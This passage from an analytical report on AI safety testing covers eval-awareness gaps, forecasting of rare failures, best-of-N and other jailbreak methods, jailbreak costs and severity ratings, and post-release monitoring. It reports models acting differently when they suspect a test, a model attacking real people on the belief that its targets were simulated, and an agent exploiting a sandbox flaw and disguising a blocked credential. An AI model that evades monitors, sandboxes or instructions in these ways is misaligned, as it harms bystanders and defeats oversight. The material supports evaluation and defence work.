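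The author calls these results very tentative because they come from a couple of days' work and one obvious trap. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws, though it almost never cheated in most of the author's purpose-built traps. A developer that tested only with such traps could conclude that the model was far more honest than its users would find it.

OpenAI found the opposite pattern in its agents, which did worse in safety tests than in comparable real work. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, and found this gap in all six. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose did. Correct and incorrect explanations shifted performance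 in opposite directions. The models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly also had the largest gaps.

This may explain why one added line had such a large effect on Fable 5.2. The line revealed both that the model was being tested and that the test measured behaviour. A model may break rules it would follow in real use if it believes a test measures hacking skill, but behave better than usual if it suspects the test measures honesty. If so, no single correction will work for every test.

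A model can also mistake real life for a test. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity evaluations, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task, by tampering with software they might use. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model reasons that nothing is real. A model that excuses its behaviour this way in a test may do the same when the harm is real.

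Testers can't count on a model's written reasoning to reveal whether it suspects a test. 凤凰网's article reports that OpenAI's agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after researchers told them that a monitor was watching. It also reports that models can now solve harder mathematics problems than before without writing any working. A model with that ability might recognize a test without showing it in the text.

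### Red teams and the worst case

Red teamers can fairly say that they are looking for the worst a model will do, not trying to imitate users. A random sample of conversations would be full of greetings and homework, and testing with it would waste most of their time.

The objection holds fully for claims that something is possible. If a red teamer finds a universal jailbreak, or testers see a model demonstrate a capability, then it exists, however little the prompt resembles ordinary use. The objection also holds for claims about a stated amount of expert effort, such as Anthropic's for Fable 5's classifiers, because those claims don't depend on how other users behave.

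Testing with prompts that differ from real use does not support claims about how often something happens. In the earlier example, a red team that tried only long conversations would measure a failure rate of 2%, which is correct for the worst kind of conversation but four times the rate users encounter. OpenAI's comparison of misaligned behaviour in GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor is also a claim about frequency. It used the company's own coding tasks, so how well it applies to customers depends on how closely their work resembles OpenAI's.

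The objection is weakest when a red team finds nothing. A worst-case search covers only the kinds of harm its testers thought to look for. Before April 2025, OpenAI's safety tests focused on deliberate misuse, but the GPT-4o update released that month harmed people who were using the model in good faith. A larger team with the same instructions would probably have missed the problem too, but a few hours of testing ordinary requests for personal advice might have exposed it.

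## Forecasting large-scale use from small tests

Even tests that match real use perfectly can miss a rare failure if there are too few of them. A developer might run 10,000 conversations before release, while customers hold billions afterwards. But if failures increased predictably with scale, the developer could use the small test to forecast failures after release. The difference in size would then support the asymmetry argument much less.

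### What a clean record rules out

Suppose a model fails in a share p of conversations. The chance that n independent tests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that would still leave a 5% chance of a clean record is the solution of:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Since ln 0.05 is about −3, the solution is p ≈ 3/n when n is large. Testers who see no failures in n tests can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. For 10,000 tests without a failure, the limit is 0.03%, which still allows up to 300,000 failures in a billion conversations. The true number could be zero, but the tests can't show that. Lowering the limit to one failure in a billion would take three billion tests without a failure.

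*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies this "rule of three" to public sets of harmful prompts. If a model has no failures on 520 prompts, the upper limit on its failure rate is 0.57%. With 2,100 prompts, the largest set the paper reviews, the limit is 0.14%. A model that fails on average once in 1,000 prompts would have a 73% chance of completing a set of 313 without a failure.

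The rule requires independent tests, but published figures often don't count those. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) notes that one Anthropic result counts tasks that the model tried 30 times each, while a Gemini report allows 5 to 30 attempts depending on the task. Thirty attempts at each of 40 tasks are not 1,200 independent trials, because a model that can't do a task may fail at it every time. Testers can estimate the chance of a new kind of failure with the Good-Turing method. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives a recent version that stays valid however often testers check the result before deciding to stop.

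### Forecasting from near misses

The 3/n rule treats all passed tests alike, although the model may have come much closer to failing some than others. A query that gets a refusal on the first attempt may get a harmful answer on the thousandth. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses such near misses to forecast failures that have not yet appeared in testing.

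Researchers first measure each query's elicitation probability p, the chance that a single answer to it shows the behaviour they are looking for. Then they examine how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of queries. The highest among 1,000 queries will usually exceed the highest among 100, and they aim to predict the highest among 100,000 without measuring them all.

To do this, they convert each probability into a score that rises with p:

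ψ = −ln(−ln p)

Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in big samples, shows that under fairly general conditions the maximum follows one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume that it is the type called Gumbel. If so, the share S of queries that score above ψ follows a straight line at the top of the range:

ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

The slope a is negative because fewer queries reach the higher scores. Jones and colleagues estimate a and b by fitting a line to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting S equal to 1/n then gives the score that one query in n will exceed:

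ψ(n) ≈ −(ln n + b)/a

The last step is to turn this score back into a probability, p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

Suppose, for example, that a developer tests 1,000 queries. The tenth most dangerous has a one-in-a-million chance of getting a harmful answer, and the most dangerous has a one-in-10,000 chance. On a line through these two points, every tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln p by two thirds, where p is the chance of a harmful answer. The forecast is then about 0.2% for the most dangerous of 10,000 queries and about 1.7% for the most dangerous of 100,000. At that rate, an attacker who found the last query and sent it 100 times would have about an 81% chance of getting a harmful answer, even though no query in the original test had more than a one-in-10,000 chance per attempt.

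### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for harmful information about 19 chemical and biological substances. A helpful-only model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. Sampling full answers to every query would have taken too much compute, so in most experiments the researchers calculated the probability that the model would produce one specific harmful sentence or a key word in it. They also wrote multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and making copies of oneself elsewhere, and measured how 100,000 sets of instructions for an AI assistant changed the model's choices.

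They compared their method, which fits a line to the top ten scores, with a simpler one that fits a normal distribution to all the scores. They report average errors in powers of ten, and the table converts these into the factors by which the forecasts were typically off.

| What they forecast | Tail method: typical error | Simpler method: typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for the most dangerous query | Factor of 50 | Factor of 250 |
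| Share of queries above a danger threshold | Factor of 6 to 7 | Factor of 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output | Factor of 20 | Factor of 300 |
| Share of instructions that lead to a misaligned choice | Factor of 11 | Factor of 13,000 |

The tail method was clearly better, but it could still be badly wrong. Its forecasts for the most dangerous query were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. The other 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average, because the typical error was a factor of 50. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so even these misses were small in absolute terms. The tail method was also less likely to give false reassurance, underestimating the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

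In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for the key word. They looked at cases in which no query in the small test produced the key word more than half the time, but at least one in the larger set did. The method predicted this in 75% of these cases, so it could usefully warn a developer whose tests have all gone well, though it would miss the other quarter.

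The forecasts used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict results for at most about 1,000 times as many. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work at larger ratios, but testing that would have required millions or billions of queries. A developer who wanted a forecast for a billion queries without exceeding the tested ratio would have to measure about a million first.

Measuring that many small probabilities used to take a very large number of samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than questioning the original model directly. The method alters the model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, samples answers from the altered model, and weights each one by how much less likely the original model was to produce it. This requires access to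 the model's parameters, which the developer has.

Angell and colleagues also found that testing only one wording of a request can be very misleading. They had another model reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective. Some rewordings changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, in one case from about 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. Forecasts based on 30% of the rewordings predicted the worst results in the other 70% well. But this was an easy test, because the forecasts covered little more than twice as many rewordings as they were based on, and the random split put versions of the same requests in both groups.

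### Repeated attempts at one request

An attacker can also keep trying variations of the same request. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, took 159 harmful requests and made small random changes to each until the model complied or they reached a limit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 0.6% of the requests when asked once in plain form, with 41% after 100 random variations, and with 78% after 10,000. For many models, the success rate after N attempts roughly followed a power law:

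−ln(success rate) ≈ aN⁻ᵇ

The constants a and b depend on the model. Curves fitted to the first 1,000 attempts predicted the success rate after up to 10,000 attempts with an average error of 4.6 percentage points, but the predictions were consistently too low for the models with the highest final rates. If the curve through the two Sonnet figures continued, 100,000 attempts would succeed on about 88% of the requests.

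This slow rise comes from differences between requests. If every attempt had a 1% chance, as *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) calculates, 90 attempts would succeed about 60% of the time and 400 attempts about 98%. In practice the easy requests succeed early and leave the hard ones, much as testing a program removes its easy bugs first. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, described the spread of difficulty with a beta distribution, a flexible curve for probabilities between 0 and 1. They derived the following rule for large N:

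success rate ≈ 1 − C N^(−α)

The constants C and α come from the fitted distribution. When α is small, many requests have almost no chance of succeeding on any one attempt, so the success rate climbs slowly. Using 100 attempts per request, Feng and colleagues predicted the success rate after 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. They also found that one attack on GPT-4.1-mini did worse than another on the first attempt but overtook it by the fifteenth, so a ranking based on single attempts can be wrong for repeated attempts.

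Later work has cast doubt on the original power law. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) notes that Hughes and colleagues drew their attempts in batches and stopped at the first success, so the attempts were not fully independent. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) showed that fitting a straight line to such data often predicts poorly, partly because the pattern in the first few attempts may not continue. They predicted better by fitting the spread of difficulty directly and spending more attempts on the hardest requests. In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) found that the exponent b drifts as the number of attempts grows. Biroli's own model, fitted to at most 100 variations per request, predicted results for 10,000, but only on small open-weight models.

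Grading errors also build up over repeated attempts. If an automated judge mislabels 1 in 1,000 harmless answers as harmful, then over 1,000 failed attempts it has a 63% chance of reporting at least one false jailbreak. To catch these errors, Hughes and colleagues checked every reported success by hand.

### Where the line breaks

All these methods assume that future queries will resemble those already measured. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, distinguish two assumptions behind the method of Jones and colleagues. The first is that the line stays straight far beyond the measured scores, and the second is that the test includes the kinds of query that will turn out to be most dangerous.

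Schwarzer and Niekum tried the method on real prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, and measured the probability that a model's answer began with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest probability was too low for all eleven models. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, they used 250 prompts to forecast the highest probability among another 2,050. The forecast was about 60 times too low, although the second set was only eight times as large.

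They also built a case in which they would know why a forecast failed. A model had to keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the prompts were specially optimised attacks. A test of 44 prompts usually contained none of these attacks, while a set of 891 usually contained at least one. The forecast could fail even though both sets came from the same mix of prompts, because the test usually missed the most dangerous kind and the other prompts were little help in predicting its effect.

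Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model itself so that its worst failures follow the line. In the password experiment, this reduced the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60. But they warn that a model trained to lower a risk score may do so without becoming safer, for example by revealing the password later in its answer.

A new idea can make the forecast wrong even if the original test was large and representative. In the invented example above, suppose somebody discovers a technique that raises every query's probability to its square root. A chance of one in a million becomes one in 1,000, and one in 10,000 becomes one in 100. The success rate of the most dangerous of 100,000 queries rises from 1.7% to 13%. Without the technique, it would take about five million queries to find one that dangerous. The technique moves the whole line by an amount that the first 1,000 measurements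 could not have revealed.

Hughes and colleagues saw this kind of shift when they combined random variation with a second known technique. The number of attempts needed to succeed on 74% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 6,000 to 274. Even an accurate curve fitted to random variation alone would not have predicted that drop.

Jones and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They varied the number of queries but not their kind, and they note that real adversaries may adapt to the model. In their misuse experiments, one model wrote all the queries for a substance from the same instructions, without using the answers to earlier ones. Kazdan and colleagues exclude attackers who use the answers to earlier attempts to improve later ones, and Biroli's model doesn't cover them either.

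### Accidents and attackers

Forecasts are most useful for accidental misbehaviour, such as a model misreporting what it has done. People who ask for help with a spreadsheet aren't looking for the model's weak points, so next month's requests will mostly resemble last month's, and a developer can sample them. Williams and colleagues made forecasts from old conversations, and most were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. Before checking GPT-5.4's real conversations, they also predicted that no new kind of misalignment would appear in more than about 0.003% of them, and they found none. For these failures, a small test can support a claim about a much larger number of uses, which weakens the asymmetry argument.

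A failure just below that limit could still occur almost 30,000 times in a billion conversations. Williams and colleagues suggest looking for rarer failures by sampling more heavily from conversations where they are likely, then correcting for the oversampling. This method would still miss failures that appear only in new kinds of use.

For deliberate attacks, a forecast that a safeguard will fail is more reliable than a forecast that it will hold. If random variation is likely to break a safeguard within 10,000 attempts, attackers can do at least that well, because anybody can automate the method. The developer should then strengthen the safeguard before release. A forecast of a million attempts applies only to random variation, and an attacker with a better method may need very few.

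Forecasts can also help testers decide where to search. Jones and colleagues used theirs to choose between a cheap model that could write many attacks and an expensive one that could write fewer but better ones. When one option was more than 100 times as effective as the other, the forecast picked the better one 79% of the time. Developers can also repeat the measurements whenever someone publishes a new technique, but each new forecast covers only that technique.

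## Which users matter for catastrophic misuse

The fourth premise of the asymmetry argument is that undiscovered failures could contribute to serious harm and reach people who would use them. A billion users could find thousands of failures without making a catastrophe any more likely if most of the people who find them don't want to hurt anyone and the few who do can't use what they get.

### The casual-user objection

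Most people use chatbots for work, school or everyday problems and never look for instructions for making a weapon. If a model produced some by mistake, they would ignore them or post a screenshot. Among the few who do look, most couldn't tell a correct procedure from a plausible wrong one, because telling them apart takes the training they hoped the model would replace. Someone with a correct procedure would still need materials, equipment, practice and a place to work unnoticed.

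On this view, only the search by a small number of skilled and malicious people matters, because the other billion users add almost no danger. A company that hires a few dozen experts to attack its model for several weeks may come close to matching that search.

One skilled person can find a jailbreak and thousands can copy it, so the objection is wrong to assume that each attacker has to work alone. Many of the people who search for jailbreaks are hobbyists who publish them to win recognition from other hobbyists. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that many jailbreakers post their finds on X rather than accept the secrecy that company bounties require. The harmless majority can therefore do much of the searching that a dangerous minority would otherwise have to do. Even if only one in a million of a billion users were dangerous, that would be 1,000 people.

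Some failures also take no skill with AI models to find. Timm and colleagues sent four models harmful requests without a jailbreak, ten times each. Grok 4.5 complied at least once with 15 of 180 technically detailed requests, seven of which concerned radiological or nuclear threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol each complied with one, and Claude Fable 5 with none. No model complied with any of another 180 requests that made the harmful purpose obvious. The requests the models complied with used specialist language, so a beginner might not have known how to phrase them.

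### Four roles

For a jailbreak to lead to catastrophic misuse, people have to find it, spread it, judge whether the model's answers are right, and carry out the attack. One person may do all four, but each takes different abilities. Finding a jailbreak takes patience and experience with AI models, and the person who does it may be well-meaning. Spreading it takes only an audience. Judging the answers takes knowledge of the subject, and carrying out the attack takes practical skill and the will to do harm.

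The number of users matters most for the first two roles. If 20 people find the same jailbreak in a year and each has a 10% chance of publishing it, the chance that at least one of them does is 88%, compared with 10% if only one person finds it. Once the jailbreak is public, further searching for it adds nothing, and the danger depends on who reads the post.

The table follows this chain for two kinds of attack, starting from 1.2 billion users. All the percentages are invented, and each applies to the people left in the row above. Both columns assume that somebody has already published a jailbreak.

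| | Biological attack | Cyberattack |
|---|---|---|
| Want to do serious harm | 1,200 (one in a million) | 120,000 (one in 10,000) |
| Have a working jailbreak | 600 (50%) | 60,000 (50%) |
| Can tell whether the answers are right | 30 (5%) | 30,000 (50%) |
| Can carry out the attack | 3 (10%) | 6,000 (20%) |

Lack of intent removes far more people than any later step, but developers can do little about it. Among the steps that a model or its safeguards can affect, skill has the largest effect on the final number in the biological column. If all 1,200 people had a jailbreak, that number would rise from three to six. If the 600 who already have a jailbreak also had the necessary knowledge and practical ability, it would rise to 600.

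Publishing a jailbreak also makes a large difference. If all 1,200 had to find their own and only 1% succeeded, the final number would be 0.06 instead of three, and access to a jailbreak would be the most restrictive step. A hobbyist who publishes a working prompt can therefore raise the risk 50-fold in this example without knowing any biology.

### What a jailbreak costs

FAR.AI estimated in July 2026 that finding a jailbreak costs an average of $58 for Grok 4.5 and probably more than $14,000 for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. A cost of $58 would deter almost nobody. The higher cost would probably put off a curious teenager or somebody acting on impulse, but an established ransomware gang or a government could easily pay it. Only one person has to pay, and if that person shared the jailbreak with a thousand others, the cost would come to about $14 per user.

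The $14,000 figure also depends on how much FAR.AI tested. It is the lowest cost consistent, at 95% confidence, with finding no universal jailbreak. If they had tested twice as many combinations without success, the figure would have roughly doubled. It is not an estimate of what a skilled person would need to spend. AISI's experts, who had inside information, had often beaten GPT-5.6's safeguards within hours.

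The low prices do not apply to biology. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* states that $58 was enough to get harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every area tested. But a universal jailbreak had to work in only one of the five areas, and the random search by Timm and colleagues found none for biology on any of the four models. They also estimated the cost of finding one for a particular area, adjusting for near-duplicates and including the cost of confirming that an attack works reliably. For Grok 4.5, the estimates outside biology ranged from $102 for chemical weapons to $206 for cyberattacks. For biology, the estimate was more than $14,200 for every model.

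The biology result is less certain than it looks, because human reviewers found that the automated grader had missed 20 of 60 successful biology jailbreaks. If it missed a third of every attack's successes, an attack that always worked would appear to work only 67% of the time, below the 75% needed to count as universal. The grader can't always have been that inaccurate, since expert-guided attacks produced ten universal biology jailbreaks for the older Grok 4.3. The defences also seem stronger against biology requests. All four companies' systems blocked at least 80% of plain biology requests before the model began to answer, while two of the four blocked no plain cyber requests at that stage.

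An attacker whom one model refuses can try another, so what matters is how much work it takes to jailbreak the easiest model that can do the job. In May 2026, it could take almost none. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, examined DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model that refused every harmful request they made directly. They then tried a jailbreak posted on social media for the previous version. It worked unchanged on every request and took about 15 minutes of effort. Two other attacks, which took 45 and 150 minutes, each succeeded 99.6% of the time.

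DeepSeek could have tried the old prompt before release, while it could still protect every copy of the model.

### Whether jailbroken models keep their ability

A jailbreak that makes a model comply can also make it worse at the task. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) measured this loss with questions that have known answers, such as school mathematics problems. Jailbroken models answered the questions but made errors in their reasoning. One attack removed most of Llama 3.1 70B's ability to solve the hardest problems in a competition mathematics dataset. If jailbreaks degraded harmful answers in the same way, an attacker who couldn't recognize the errors would follow bad instructions.

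Jailbreaks reduce the performance of more capable models much less. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five sets of multiple-choice science questions, mostly about biology. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its normal score. Claude Opus 4.6, set to reason for as long as it could, lost 7.7%. Even when jailbroken, it did better on every set than the older Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak. Many of the jailbreaks hid the request in a complicated code, which the weaker models often failed to decode.

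The strongest attack in the study barely reduced ability. It got past Anthropic's classifiers on 92% to 100% of harmful biology prompts, depending on the model, and lowered Opus 4.6's score by only 2%. Struppek and colleagues likewise found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding. Zhu and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, advise developers who argue that a model is safe not to rely on jailbreaks making it less capable.

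Attackers may still lose more performance than these scores suggest. Zhu and colleagues tried ten ways of prompting each jailbroken model and reported the best result. They could tell which was best because they had the correct answers, which an attacker wouldn't have. Losses were also larger on questions that needed more reasoning. In a preliminary experiment where a version of Opus 4.6 acted as an agent on a longer task, the average loss was 40%.

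Even rare errors matter when a procedure has many steps and nobody can check them. If each of 30 steps has a 99% chance of being right, the whole procedure is right 74% of the time. At 95% a step, it is right only 21% of the time. An expert who can spot a wrong step is much better off, so it still matters who judges the answers even when the jailbreak barely reduces the model's accuracy.

### Trials with novices

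Researchers have given models to beginners to test whether the models can supply the missing knowledge. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared how novices with AI and novices with only the internet performed on biology tasks done on a computer ("in silico"). The study found that AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. On a test of practical virology, the average score rose from 5.1% to 27.7%.

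Results in a real laboratory were much less clear. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomized trial in which people with little laboratory experience attempted five tasks that model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. According to Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the 153 participants had eight weeks for the tasks. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use leading AI models from mid-2025.

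In the group with AI, 5.2% (about four people) completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% (about five people) of the internet-only group. With so few successes, the trial can't rule out that AI tripled the odds of success or cut them to a fifth. The AI group did better on 16 of 17 measures, which hints at a real but modest benefit, but the same people produced all 17 results, so they aren't 17 independent pieces of evidence.

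The two studies are consistent if AI helps beginners answer questions much more than it helps them do hands-on work. In the chain above, that would raise the 5% who can judge the answers but have little effect on the 10% who can act on them. Professional forecasters and biology experts also seem to think that later steps would offset part of any gain. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports their views on a hypothetical repeat of the laboratory trial in which AI made novices five times as successful. They associated that result with only a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused disease outbreak.

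The models in the laboratory trial are now more than a year old, and Anthropic judges that Mythos 5 can give significant help with known biological weapons. The trial's null result from 2025 is therefore weak evidence about current models. The trial also left out trained biologists, who are far more likely to finish a dangerous project and might benefit from different kinds of help.

### Documented misuse

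The most detailed account of an armed group using AI comes from Antonia Juelich, a researcher affiliated with Cambridge University, who interviewed former members of Boko Haram's factions in Nigeria, mostly in 2023 and 2024. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) calls her report one of the first field-based studies of its kind.

The group divided up the roles, which the casual-user objection assumes people would not do. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* describes repeated training sessions that foreign operatives ran between 2023 and 2025. At one, trainers handed out laptops and taught about 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters how to prompt and jailbreak models. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that factions then set up AI teams of five to 20 people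 to support daily operations. Most of these people didn't have to discover a jailbreak themselves, and some of their colleagues already knew how to build bombs.

Former members said they had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to plan attacks, design explosive devices and repair weapons, according to the German broadcaster DW. eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks* notes that the fighters also drew on the internet and on foreign and local expertise. Interviews can show that they used AI and thought it helped, but not how many attacks would have failed without it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that some former members said they would be willing to use chemical or biological weapons. None of these accounts describes a group that made a biological weapon with a model's help.

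Cybercrime provides clearer examples of AI doing the attackers' work. In 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign in which AI agents found vulnerabilities, moved through networks and stole data from government agencies and technology companies with little human oversight. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Russian cybercriminals have also used jailbreaks. Some misuse needs neither a jailbreak nor much skill. North Korean operatives with minimal coding ability have used AI to hold engineering jobs at large American companies, and there is no obvious reason for a model to refuse ordinary programming requests.

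*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, predicts that AI's effect on terrorism will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". The Boko Haram interviews largely support that view, since they describe a group getting better at things it already did. They are weaker evidence about catastrophic attacks, which are so rare that a few years of experience can't reveal much about them.

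### Rating the severity of a jailbreak

After the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic drafted a severity scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity. It runs from CJS-0, for findings that are merely informative, to CJS-4, for critical ones. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four criteria, and the total determines its level. They can raise the level if it seems to understate the danger, but can't lower it.

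The table applies the criteria to the jailbreak that Amazon's researchers found by asking Fable 5 to fix code. The judgments in the last column are illustrative and not Anthropic's scores.

| Criterion | Scores high if | Amazon's jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The output takes even experts well beyond their existing tools | None shown: weaker models found the same flaws |
| Breadth | The same technique works on many tasks and targets | Moderate: it worked on several flaws, but mainly to find and patch them |
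| Ease of weaponization | Turning it into an attack takes little effort or skill with AI models | Moderate: the request was simple, but the researchers then worked by hand in several steps |
| Discoverability | The technique is public or easy to find | High: news reports described it |

A jailbreak with no capability gain is rated CJS-0 whatever its other scores, so Amazon's jailbreak would be rated CJS-0 on the published evidence. If even a small gain were proven, the other three scores would also count, and the rating could be several levels higher. CNAS (2026), another Washington think tank, described the jailbreak's exact severity as still contested in late June.

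A jailbreak's rating can change while the model's behaviour stays the same. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software. This would have been a serious jailbreak in December 2021, before any other tool could find the flaw, but it would add no capability today because every security scanner detects Log4Shell. At the other end of the scale, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) lists a public prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks, which Anthropic rates CJS-4.

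Comparing a jailbreak with existing tools is sensible, but if a rival company releases an equally capable model with weak safeguards, attackers gain less from jailbreaking the better-protected one. Jailbreaks of the better-protected model could then get lower ratings even though attackers overall have become more dangerous.

The criteria cover most of the four roles. Discoverability is how easily an attacker can obtain the jailbreak, and ease of weaponization depends on how much skill with AI models the attacker needs to use it. Capability gain covers the judge's role, because a jailbreak scores lower if an expert has to sort its good outputs from its bad ones. The scale has no criterion for how many people want to attack or whether they have the materials. This matters less for cyberattacks, which need few physical materials, than it would for biological attacks.

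Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* warns that the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, the software-security scale that Anthropic used as a model, rates how bad a flaw could be in theory but not whether anyone is exploiting it. The newsletter cites research in which choosing flaws to repair by severity score alone worked no better than choosing at random. It also objects that a jailbreak of a customer-service chatbot is far less dangerous than the same jailbreak of an agent with access to a company's live systems. It argues that an independent body, rather than the AI companies, should run the jailbreak scale.

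### Many moderate attackers or a few capable ones

The damage done by moderately skilled cyberattackers adds up. In the invented example, 6,000 people could carry out an attack. If each caused $50,000 of damage on average, the total would be $300 million, and blocking half of them would prevent about half the damage. These attackers can also correct their own mistakes, because they see at once when a program fails to break into a computer. Once an attack works, they can use it against thousands of targets.

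Biological misuse depends on far fewer people. In the example, only three could carry out an attack, so one more trained microbiologist with the same intentions would increase the danger by a third. A thousand more people who couldn't grow a culture would add almost nothing. They would also find it harder to notice and understand their mistakes, since a failed experiment can take weeks and have many possible causes. The most destructive cyberattacks, such as those on power grids, may also depend on a small number of people, because few attackers understand the equipment well enough to cause lasting damage.

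The fourth premise is therefore stronger for ordinary cybercrime than for biology. A larger user base brings more attackers with more varied targets, and a small team of testers can't try everything they will. In biology, most users matter only because one of them might publish a jailbreak that a capable attacker could use. Testers can prepare for that by assuming the safeguards will fail and measuring how much the model helps trained biologists with the safeguards removed. If it helps them a great deal, a single published jailbreak could be dangerous even if nearly everyone who tries it is harmless.

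## Repair, monitoring and restricted access after release

A company that runs a model on its own computers keeps learning about it after release. It can read the traffic, close accounts, and change a classifier within days without asking customers to install anything. This counts against the fifth premise of the asymmetry argument, that developers cannot foresee failures or repair them in time.

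Whether a repair comes fast enough depends partly on who finds the failure first. Suppose 1,000 equally skilled people are searching for one dangerous jailbreak, and 990 would report it while 10 would misuse it. The chance that one of the 10 finds it first is 1%. If half of the well-meaning people would keep quiet or couldn't reach the company, the chance that an attacker finds it before anyone reports it is about 2%. Even when someone reports it first, attackers can still find the jailbreak themselves until the company repairs it.

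### Learning by gradual release

OpenAI uses the term "iterative deployment" for its policy of releasing models step by step and learning from each one. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that the company used to expect a sudden jump from AI systems that solve toy problems to ones that change the world. At that time it treated its models with great caution and initially withheld GPT-2 for fear of misuse. It now expects a series of gradually more useful systems, and holds that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety" because what it learns from one system can make the next one safer.

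After two years of offering GPT-3 and other models to outside developers, OpenAI reported that misuse often took different forms from the ones it had feared most. Tests designed around those fears would have missed much of this misuse.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model, trained to work on its own for very long periods, that the company gave to some of its staff. Earlier models had usually given up when they met the limits of their sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what a program can access. This model often kept trying. During one internal evaluation, OpenAI told it to post its results only to Slack, but the benchmark's instructions said to submit them publicly on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a flaw in the sandbox and then published the results on GitHub. In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using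 a login credential, so the model disguised the credential and tried again.

OpenAI's existing tests had not caught this behaviour. The company paused access, built new tests from the incidents, and trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks. It also added a monitor that can pause the session. The monitor reads the whole sequence of actions, because each action can look harmless by itself. OpenAI then replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. Several weeks after restoring access, it had seen no serious attempt to get round the safeguards.

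More testing of the old kind would probably not have exposed these failures. But the users were OpenAI's own staff, under close monitoring, so the case is much stronger evidence for a small first release than for giving a new model to a billion people. The replay covered only kinds of failure OpenAI already knew about, and OpenAI published no counts from it.

OpenAI has since made stages like these part of its rules. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes reviews before a model moves from research to staff use and again before public release. A central system can also stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

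### When the harm comes first

A company that learns from failures has to let some happen, and the first could be a disaster. OpenAI quickly closed the model's submission on GitHub, but other people had already copied the idea, and several later record-setting entries credited it. The idea was only a faster way to train a small language model, but if the model had published instructions for a weapon, closing the page would also have been too late. Banning a user has the same limitation, because the user keeps the answers already received.

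OpenAI accepts that some harms could be permanent, up to an "irrecoverable loss of human thriving". It says that if a model's risks became unacceptable, it might limit access to trusted users, or release things the model had made instead of the model itself.

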